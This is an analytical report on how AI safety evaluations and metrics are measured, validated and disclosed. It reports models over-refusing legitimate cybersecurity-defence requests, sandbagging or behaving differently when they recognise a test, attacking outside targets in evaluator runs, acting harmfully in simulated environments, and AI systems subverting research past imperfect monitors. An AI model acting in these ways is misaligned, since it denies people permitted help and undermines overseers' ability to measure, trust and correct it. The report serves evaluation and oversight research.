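Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with models from 2024. They estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused, and compliance with 39 dangerous open-ended requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. The researchers then considered two illustrative limits on the chemistry score. If the limit were 60%, o1 might still be safe to offer through an interface, but GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards first. If it were 80%, both could be deployed, and GPT-4o's compliance would be a warning about later models.

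A review of what companies had disclosed by early 2025 found that few had tested their models both with and without safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often it refused. Meta's public account of its chemical and biological testing of Llama 3.1 was a single sentence that didn't make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model had no safety evaluation. OpenAI did better, comparing both versions of o1 in detail. Outside evaluators mostly tested safeguarded models, perhaps because companies gave them nothing else. OpenAI's Astra card also contains both kinds of evidence.

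One objection is that a developer needs to show only that a model can't do harm or that it always refuses to, not both. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also guide planning for worst cases and future models. The objection seems right for the decision to launch a weak model, but it is much less convincing for a model like Astra, which OpenAI already treats as dangerous in biology. The case for releasing such a model depends on its safeguards, and only tests without them can show how much harm the model could do if they fail.

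### Marginal and absolute risk

A model's absolute risk is the total risk of harm from its use. Its marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* uses the example of someone looking for instructions to make explosives. A web search may already provide them, so an evaluation of marginal risk should measure what the model supplies beyond that. The Forum suggests measuring absolute risk for some other questions, such as whether a system shows harmful bias at all.

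Suppose 5% of novices complete a laboratory task using web search, and 8% complete it with a model's help. A developer deciding whether to release the model mostly needs the 3-percentage-point difference, while a public health agency deciding how much to spend on preparing for outbreaks needs the 8%. Most biology scores in model reports don't give either figure.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, and developers can choose one that makes the increase look small. If each of five successive models raises the success rate by 3 points and each report uses the previous model as its baseline, every report will describe a small increase, even though the rate will have risen from 5% to 20% overall. This can happen when developers compare a new model with one they have already judged safe, a common practice that the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. The Forum notes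 that many developers may decide in advance how large an increase, or how long an interval, will trigger a fuller assessment, which is a partial remedy. A fixed baseline such as web search without AI would prevent the problem, though it will become less realistic as more people use AI for ordinary searches.

For propensity metrics, the absolute rate usually matters more than how it compares with another model's rate. Astra tries to get around restrictions much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but a customer deciding what access to give Astra has to plan for how often it still does so.

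### What a safety metric adds to a capability score

More capable models do better on most tests, including many that are meant to measure safety. If a safety score rises with general ability, readers learn little from it that they couldn't learn from an ordinary benchmark. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how often this happens. They used principal component analysis to combine 26 chat models' results on a dozen general benchmarks into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in those results. They then oriented each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated how closely the models' ranking on it matched their ranking on capability.

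| Benchmark or metric | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| RMS calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 0.20 |
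| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to attempts to bypass refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lack of hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked general capability or computing power. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. They recommended that anyone introducing a safety evaluation report its correlation with capability.

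Two of the metrics Ren and colleagues studied are supposed to measure calibration, but their formulas can give very different results. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both have an RMS calibration error of zero. The Brier score also penalises uncertainty, so the more accurate model scores better, with 0.09 against 0.24 (lower is better). Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between the Brier score and accuracy.

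A metric that correlates strongly with general ability can still be informative. Ren and colleagues correlated ranks, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance in rankings unexplained. Some of that 19% will be noise, but some may come from the models that matter most, such as one that knows far more about pathogens than its general ability would predict. A developer could publish the score it expected from the model's general ability next to the actual score, so that readers could see the gap.

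A metric's relevance also depends on the claim it is used to support. The Frontier Model Forum wants the benchmarks that developers use for relative assessments to correlate strongly with broader capabilities, so that developers can infer dangerous abilities without testing for each one. This is compatible with the worry about safetywashing, because a test that tracks general ability can be a good low-effort warning of dangerous abilities and still be poor evidence that a developer has made its models safer.

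In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report a later test, which they describe as exploratory, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They found that the link with capability depends on the scoring rule even within one benchmark. R-Judge asks models to say whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16. The second metric appears more independent of capability, but a program that called every record safe would get a perfect score on it. Ren and colleagues had also cautioned that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality.

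Wang and colleagues also show that these correlations can be unstable. The correlation of 0.16 was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. Reporting a correlation with capability therefore requires a fairly large set of models, updated as new ones come out.

A more direct approach is to check whether a safety score predicts another safety result after adjusting for general knowledge. Wang and colleagues tried this with AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. After they adjusted for two knowledge tests, models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. The estimate is very uncertain (their interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97), and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. Still, the result suggests that AgentHarm measures something about harmful compliance that a knowledge test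 would not.

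## Scientific soundness: does the number measure what it claims?

A metric can address an important harm and still give a misleading number. Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on tests somebody built. The score can be wrong because the test rewards the wrong conduct, the sample is small, the grader makes mistakes, or the model behaves differently in a test than elsewhere. Readers can calculate the size of some of these errors if the developer publishes enough detail, but they can work out only the likely direction of others.

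### When refusing is the wrong answer

Anthropic uses "safety evaluation" to mean a test of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, which excludes capability metrics such as the virology score. Such a test is meant to measure whether the model did the right thing given what the user wrote. The easiest measure is the refusal rate, the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. When users ask for help building a weapon, refusing is usually close to the right thing, so the refusal rate is a fairly good measure.

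A metric that rewards refusal works badly for conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that refuses every question on the subject would score well without ever offering support or directing anyone to human help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic as saying, "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure."

Suppose a test has 100 conversations. In 20 of them the user asks for methods of self-harm, and in the other 80 a distressed user wants to talk or find help. Model A refuses all 100. Model B withholds the methods in 19 of the 20 and gives good support in 76 of the 80, refusing the other four. B handles 95 conversations well and A handles at most 20, but ranking the models by refusal rate puts A first, with 100% to B's 23%. A would still rank first if the test dropped the 80 supportive conversations, with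 100% to B's 95%. The test has to include people the model should help and count refusing them as a failure.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, can be common in practice. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 real interactions from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but 12.2% were refused outright. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to attack) and 34.3% for malware analysis, but zero for log analysis, which uses few words that sound like an attack. The model was 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even if the user had explained that they were defending the system.

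A deeper problem with refusal rates is that a model can score well by reacting to particular words. A model that refuses any prompt containing the word "payload" would do well on harmful prompts full of such words, but an attacker who phrased the request differently might get an answer. Harmless prompts that use the same words would reveal this behavior. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, a benchmark of over 1,010 adversarial prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime, therefore pairs each prompt with a harmless counterpart and reports separate scores for risk and over-refusal.

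Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the two kinds of failure, using four public evaluations and a new test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. An index makes it easier to compare many models, but it can hide the balance between the failures. If an index averaged the share of harmful requests blocked and the share of harmless ones answered, a model with rates of 98% and 62% would score 80, the same as a model with 80% on both. A hospital and a bank could reasonably prefer different models, so developers should publish the two rates even if they also publish an index.

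Even two rates are too coarse for conversations about users' wellbeing, because an answer can be poor without being harmful or a refusal. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for grants, recommends splitting the construct into dimensions that a grader can pass or fail separately. For self-harm, a grader might check whether the model withheld dangerous details, responded to the person's distress, and pointed to human help. Anthropic also wants results reported by severity, so that many good answers to mild cases don't hide bad answers to the worst ones.

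The length of the conversation matters too. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Even without escalation, a model with an independent 2% chance of failing on each message would have a 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% chance of failing at least once in five messages, while a single-message test would measure only the 2%.

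A harmful answer is also only a proxy for harm. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes whether a model can provide particular information from whether that information helps a malicious actor. Testers can answer the first question from the model's output alone, but the second requires evidence about people, which is why researchers run uplift studies.

### How much of a score is chance

Suppose the construct is right and graders find 8 harmful answers in a random sample of 400. The observed rate is 2%, but another 400 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For small rates, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

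(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96. With p = 0.02 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.9%. The true rate could be half the published figure or nearly double it. (The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.6% to 3.4%, which puts both ends too low.)

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test may still give them in use. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a developer that found none can rule out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%. Dividing three by the number of answers gives the approximate upper limit for other sample sizes. To show that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 answers, a developer needs about 30,000 answers without one.

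As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several messages and at least 1,000 for simpler tests with a single message. A model that passed all 100 could still have a true failure rate of 3%. That may be enough for deciding what to fix next, but it is weak support for a claim that a serious failure is very rare.

Comparing models takes more data than most readers would guess. If an older model gives 16 harmful answers in 400 and its successor gives 8 in 400, the developer can truthfully report that the observed rate has halved, but the models may be equally safe, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 4.4 percentage points to a rise of 0.4. With 160 and 80 harmful answers in 4,000 each, the interval would be a fall of 1.3 to 2.7 points, and the improvement would be clear.

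Some differences are too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Astra made 60 attacks on outside targets in 499 runs under one set of instructions and 2 in 500 under another. The corresponding intervals are about 9.5–15.2% and 0.1–1.4%.

These calculations assume the answers are independent. Testers often run the same prompt several times, and a model that fails once on a prompt is more likely to fail on it again. If the 400 answers came from 40 prompts with ten runs each, and the correlation between runs of the same prompt were 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 73 independent answers. The interval around 2% would then be about 0.5% to 8.4%. A reader who knows only the total of 400 can't tell which interval applies.

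### Errors by the grader

Developers usually can't pay people to read every answer, so they use another AI model as the grader. The grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it marks as harmful, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers it marks as harmful. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% will on average mark about 2.9% of the model's answers as harmful, nearly three times the true rate.

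Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are harmful and the grader catches 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless answers. The developer therefore sees 288 flags and an observed rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. More than two-thirds of the flags are mistakes. A developer that knows the grader's error rates can correct the figure:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

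This gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.01, the true 1%. Without the correction, progress also looks smaller than it is. If the next model's true rate were 0.5%, the observed rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.4%.

The correction works only if the developer knows the false-positive rate precisely. If that rate were 1%, the same 288 flags would imply that 2.1% of answers were truly harmful, and if it were 2.5%, they would imply 0.4%. Suppose the developer had checked the grader on 100 answers that experts had labeled harmless, and it flagged two. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate would be about 0.6% to 7%, far too wide to correct a figure of 2.9%. When harmful answers are rare, it's often better for people to read all the flagged answers, plus a sample of the unflagged ones to look for misses.

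*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for a grader in real use. Anthropic has Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

The reference here is the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. If both systems miss the same kind of harm, the true sensitivity is below 78%. But if Claude catches misuse that the classifier misses, the comparison counts a correct flag as a false positive. This may well happen, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

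Anthropic's advice to grant applicants lists using a model to grade itself or related models as a common fault. The advice doesn't rule out using self-assessment to look for misuse, where other defences may catch what it misses. The fault would be more serious in a published comparison of models, because a grader that gave related models inflated scores would favour the company that built it.

Agreement with experts is a better check, but testers often have few expert labels. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues built a trial benchmark of teenagers' mental-health conversations and reported that their AI grader agreed exactly with expert judgments on 77% of 30 sampled items (95% interval about 59% to 88%). The disagreements arose mainly where the expert inferred something the teenager had not put into words, which is worrying because the test deliberately includes indirect disclosures.

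### Errors that a larger sample does not remove

A confidence interval accounts only for random error. If testers prompt a model badly, asking ten times as many questions will narrow the interval but won't correct for the bad prompting. The table gives the usual direction of three such systematic errors.

| Source of error | Effect on a capability score | Effect on a propensity or safeguard metric |
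|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low, so the model looks less dangerous | Safeguards look stronger, because the attacks on them were weak |
| Contamination | Too high | The model looks safer, because it has learned the expected answers |
| Recognition of the test | Too low if the model underperforms on purpose | Misbehaviour usually looks rarer, but can look more common |

Elicitation can greatly change a score. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Google DeepMind gave a model one attempt at each task in its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. If the score were a plain success rate and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would be enough to produce this change, since 1 − 0.85⁸ = 0.73.

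Which score is sound depends on the threat. Someone using a model to write software can run each attempt and keep the best, so the higher score is closer to what they would get. A novice in a laboratory may need weeks to discover that an attempt has failed, so they would benefit less from repeated answers. A developer should choose the number of attempts to match the threat model, and publish results for more than one number of attempts if it is unsure which fits.

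Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. In a test of dangerous knowledge, it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. Contamination is worse in a test of refusals, because the model may have learned to refuse those particular prompts and still comply with new ones.

Scale Labs guards against contamination by keeping about half of the Fortress prompts private. A developer could also use such a split to estimate how much contamination inflates a score. If a model refused 96% of the public harmful prompts and 88% of equally difficult private ones, the public figure would probably be about 8 points too high. Astra scored lower on OpenAI's questions about published protocols (41.36%) than on those about unpublished ones (48.44%). Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, but these are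 different tests and may not be equally difficult, so the comparison doesn't rule out contamination.

A model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in about half of Apollo Research's samples at the highest reasoning setting. If a model misbehaved in 2% of all samples but never in the half where it showed awareness, its rate in the other half would be 4%, twice the published figure. The gap could be larger, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

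A model that recognises a test can also hide its capabilities. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that models could "sandbag", or deliberately do worse, on tests of dangerous abilities. They might do this to improve their chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring they face. A low score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise the test.

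A test can also overstate the risk. Anthropic recreated this year's cybersecurity incidents involving its models in a simulation and tested two other models there. Both took harmful actions less often than Claude Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that the company found concerning. In every case, the model acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. The models might have held back if they had believed the targets were real, or they might mistake a real system for a simulation, which would be just as bad for its owner. Readers given only the rate would have had no reason to share Anthropic's caution about generalising from the result.

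More realistic tests should reduce the problem, and Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real internal use. Nobody knows how much this helps, because the methods for measuring awareness are imperfect. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, introduces many more sources of variance.

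### Common failures in 210 benchmarks

Yu and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how often safety benchmarks have such faults. They coded 210 benchmarks by hand for which risks each one was designed to detect, how it turned results into a measure of risk, and how it related its scores to the real world.

| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges uncertainty | 198 |
| Evaluates on fixed, predefined data | 186 |
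| Tests only known types of risk, with triggers set in advance | 170 |
| Uses pass/fail proportions as its main or only metric | 166 |
| Tests single, isolated exchanges | 143 |
| Grounds its definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| Explicitly specifies the risks it covers | 72 |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 |
| Gives a principled justification for those levels | 14 |

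Nearly all the benchmarks mention uncertainty, but typically only in a disclaimer. Some report confidence intervals, and a few repeat their runs or vary the wording of the prompts. The way they measure severity is a bigger problem. If one model gives two rude answers in 100 and another gives one usable set of weapons instructions in 100, a pass/fail rate makes the second model look twice as safe. A scale from 1 to 5 helps only if the benchmark's developers can explain why a 4 is worse than a 3 and by how much. Most developers who used a scale couldn't point to any prior research, standard or policy to support it.

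The counts also have limits. Yu and colleagues describe them as indicative trends because the coding was manual. The review gives equal weight to a benchmark that every developer uses and one that nobody uses, so it describes the supply of benchmarks better than the contents of model reports. Some of the features are faults only for certain purposes. Fixed data, for example, makes models easier to compare, though it also makes contamination more likely.

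One remedy in the review is to weight failure rates by how often people make the relevant requests. In the trial benchmark on teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases involving suicide attempts with injury. After adjusting for platform use, severity and other factors, Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's burden of potential harm was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the difference comes from the estimated share of users, which was 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude.

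The weighted figure suits a health agency deciding which company to approach first, but a parent choosing between the two products should look at the equal failure rates. For biological weapons, the weighting could be seriously misleading, because very few users would request help with them and multiplying by prevalence would give a tiny number, even though a single success could be catastrophic. The calculation would also need to include severity, and nobody has good data on that.

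### What outsiders need to see

To make the calculations above, an outsider needs the number of distinct prompts, the number of runs, the grader's error rates and the conditions of the test. Publishing inputs also lets readers find mistakes. The review by Yu and colleagues calculates exposure to harmful answers as (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence of the request, and applies this formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. For sexual content, the stated refusal rate of 84.8% and prevalence of 5.93% give 0.9%, but the paper's table has 0.12%. For violence and extremism, the formula gives 0.15%, but the table has 1.15%. Readers could not have found these mistakes if Yu and colleagues had published only the final column.

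McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies to develop STREAM, their standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. It comes with a three-page template for developers and a rubric that outsiders can use to grade a report. The relevance items were covered earlier, and the others match the errors described here quite closely, as this summary shows.

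| Possible error | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|
| Chance | Number of test items and runs, average or maximum scores, and a measure of uncertainty |
| Grading | Type of question, scoring method, origin and quality control of the grading criteria; agreement between human graders, or whether the developer compared an automated grader with humans or other graders |
| Weak elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation techniques and results under alternative conditions |
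| Misleading comparison with people | Who took the test, how the developer recruited and motivated them, and how their test differed from the model's; if nobody did, why not, and what else the score can be compared with |
| Unsupported conclusion | How the evidence leads to the conclusion, what would have falsified it, forecasts of near-term performance, time allowed for interpreting results, and notable disagreements |

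The item on question types matters because, as Anthropic warns and Ryan notes, results can change with the choice between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, or even with the order of the options. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3 report, for which the company changed a public protocol test from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The change probably improved the test, but it also means that readers can't compare the score with published results for the original version and need to know exactly what changed.

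STREAM grades how well a developer reports an evaluation, not the evaluation itself, so a developer could get a high grade for a worthless metric by disclosing everything about a test of 20 trivia questions. The checklist also has no separate item for contamination or for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. The latter in particular now seems important enough to deserve one.

In their October 2025 comparison, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti found that none of the three reports included a sample question, so readers can't judge construct validity for themselves. The reports also didn't state what result would have overturned the developer's conclusion, which means the company can decide what a score means after seeing it.

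The second gap remains. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's report on a later model, thezvi complains that readers still don't know what kind of higher number would have triggered the company's next biology threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Without a trigger stated in advance, outsiders can't tell how close 15 days is to the threshold.

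Companies may publish even less detail about other kinds of test. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considered these the only tests whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, because example questions are usually available. For the other tests, some of which were closer to real misuse, the companies' reports didn't include enough information to tell what the results meant. A company that runs more ambitious tests can therefore produce a report that is harder to check.

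The EU's Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to run evaluations that are reproducible and have both internal validity, meaning that the result is true of the test as run, and external validity, meaning that it holds in the conditions the company cares about. Anthropic gives a simple example of external validity in its guidance to grant applicants: researchers studying risk in a consumer chatbot shouldn't test the model through its programming interface, where it may behave differently. Under a separate requirement on elicitation, the Code's signatories must minimise the risk of drawing out too little of the model's ability and of being deceived by the model during the test. These requirements are demanding, but the evidence that a company has met them goes mainly to the AI Office, so the public has to rely on the regulator's judgment.

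*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* proposes that a major machine-learning conference publicly enforce part of this. Reproducing a safety result requires more than the test questions. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model and date of access, the random seeds, the system prompt, the grader's version and the scoring rubric, because even small changes to a prompt may substantially affect the result. A conference can reject a paper that lacks these details, but it has no power over a system card that a company posts on its own website. A reproducible result can also be invalid, as with Model A's perfect refusal rate in the self-harm example, which anyone could reproduce.

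The main objection to such standards is that the details can be dangerous. A sample question about a pathogen might teach someone something harmful, and a full description of successful elicitation could show people how to misuse the model. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic has begun a broader version of this arrangement by giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

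The objection is a strong reason to withhold sample questions and elicitation methods, but a weak reason to withhold most of what a reader needs to check a score. The number of prompts, the confidence interval, the grader's agreement with experts and the result that would have changed the company's conclusion don't help anyone make a pathogen, so a developer needs a different reason to withhold them.

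## Feasibility: can the metric be produced and published?

A developer may leave out a metric because it can't produce the number or because it doesn't want to publish it. Producing a metric takes money, expert labour, time before release, and access to the model or to internal records. Publishing it can reveal hazardous details, trade secrets or private information about staff. Some metrics are easy to produce but risky to publish, and others are the reverse. A company knows roughly how it divides its computing power between projects, so it can easily produce that figure, but competitors could learn a lot from it. An uplift study in a laboratory is slow and expensive, but its headline result would be of very little use to an attacker.

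Problems with producing a metric and problems with publishing it also have different remedies. More money or a later release date can make a metric possible to produce, but if publishing it would reveal a trade secret, the developer has to publish less detail or restrict who sees it.

### Fourteen ways to measure the automation of AI research

Companies increasingly use AI systems to build their next ones. This could bring dangerous capabilities sooner and make the work harder for people to check, so the extent of automation matters for safety. As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says access to this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

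*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Alan Chan and four co-authors, proposes 14 metrics that would fill some of the gaps. It rates each metric for feasibility and for sensitivity, which here means how much a company or its staff could lose from disclosure. The table shows seven of the metrics. The paper recommends confidential reporting to governments for the last four and names no recipient for the first three, which are less sensitive.

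| Metric | What it measures | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research evaluations | Scores on tasks such as replicating published papers | High | Low | Not specified |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | High | Low | Not specified |
| Researcher time allocation | Time spent on coding, meetings, reviewing AI output and so on | Moderate | Low to moderate | Not specified |
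| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development | High | Moderate | Government |
| Distribution of compute | Computing power used for training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | Moderate to high | High | Government |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High | Government |
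| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of attempts by AI systems to undermine real research work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Government |

The easiest metrics to produce reuse data that companies already have. Capital share, for example, can be calculated from a company's accounts. If a company spends $3 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on salaries and everything else, its capital share is 75%. A rising share could mean that AI is doing more of the researchers' work, but it could also have other causes. If higher chip prices raised the computing bill to $4 billion, the share would rise to 80% with no change in automation.

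Subversion incidents are much harder to count. The company has to define an incident, build monitoring that can detect one, and judge whether the AI system was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The count also depends on the quality of the monitoring. Suppose AI systems make 20 subversion attempts every quarter. Monitors that catch 60% of them would record 12 incidents, and monitors that catch 90% would record 18. The published number would rise by half even though the systems behaved no worse.

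Another of the 14 metrics could help correct for this. In an oversight red-teaming experiment, testers instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a copy of the company's working environment and record how often the monitors catch it. A company that recorded 12 incidents and knew its detection rate was 60% could estimate the true number as 12 / 0.6 = 20. The estimate would still be rough, because instructed sabotage may look different from unprompted sabotage. It would also take more work to produce, since Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of these experiments as low to moderate too.

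The oversight metric that requires the most effort is based on a sample of AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. The company would record who reviewed each item, what defects it had, and when someone found them. People and AI systems often write parts of the same item, so the company would need a way to label who or what wrote each part. Defects in scientific work may also not be found until long afterwards.

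Many of the metrics measure automation that has already happened, so a worrying trend may appear when there is little time left to respond. Benchmark scores give earlier warning, but it's hard to predict from them how much a company's research will speed up.

Companies should treat the feasibility ratings as a rough ordering, because they are judgments without estimates in hours or dollars and aren't entirely consistent. In their summary of recommendations, Chan and colleagues list the survey on high-stakes decisions among the easiest ways to start tracking oversight and say that counting subversion incidents takes somewhat more effort. But in their detailed ratings, both metrics have the same feasibility, "low to moderate".

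### Reasons to keep a metric confidential

The case for confidentiality varies between metrics. Compute figures reveal a company's resources and the productivity of its research, which is why Chan and colleagues rate them as highly sensitive. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. Reports of subversion incidents could reveal specific vulnerabilities and undermine confidence in a company's products. A company has good reason to withhold details of a vulnerability, at least until it has fixed the flaw. Protecting confidence in its products is a much weaker reason, because customers who would lose confidence probably need the information.

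Staff privacy matters most for the time allocation metric, since the proposed software could use AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. Chan and colleagues suggest publishing only medians and means across all researchers. This protects individuals in a large company, but not if the company breaks the figures down by small teams, because the median for a team of three is one person's figure.

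For the most sensitive metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide aggregates. But companies can learn a lot about each other from an average over only a few of them. If five companies have an average capital share of 70%, one with a share of 80% can work out that the other four average (5 × 70 − 80) / 4 = 67.5%. With only two companies, each could work out the other's figure exactly. Members of the public couldn't tell which company was furthest from the average, although that might be what they most need to know. Aggregates are therefore useful for following the industry, but much less useful for holding one company to account.

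A developer can also make a metric less sensitive by publishing less detail. One of the 14 metrics is a list of what AI systems may do inside the company without human approval. An attacker could use a full list to find weak controls, but would learn much less from a statement that AI systems can't change production code on their own. A statement of official policy could still mislead readers, because staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without looking at them.

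Companies can also decide that the public benefit of disclosure outweighs the commercial cost, as OpenAI did in November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company published internal figures on how well its models predict text. The post acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but treats shared safety measures as more urgent. For a text of N tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), the metric is:

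log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it)

Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. OpenAI can produce the metric with little effort because the company has tracked it for years.

Comparing the figures between companies is harder. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total log loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, they score 1.0 and 1.25, although they predict it equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix the tokenization problem, but the metric would still cover only pre-training, and OpenAI's graph shows little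 difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published its own metric, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person sets the general goal and supervises, and AI does most of the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal work records and put 26% of its AI research and development work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

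Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company's post introducing the index. This probably makes regular publication much easier, because people would otherwise have to read a very large number of records. But it also means that Claude helps to rate its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

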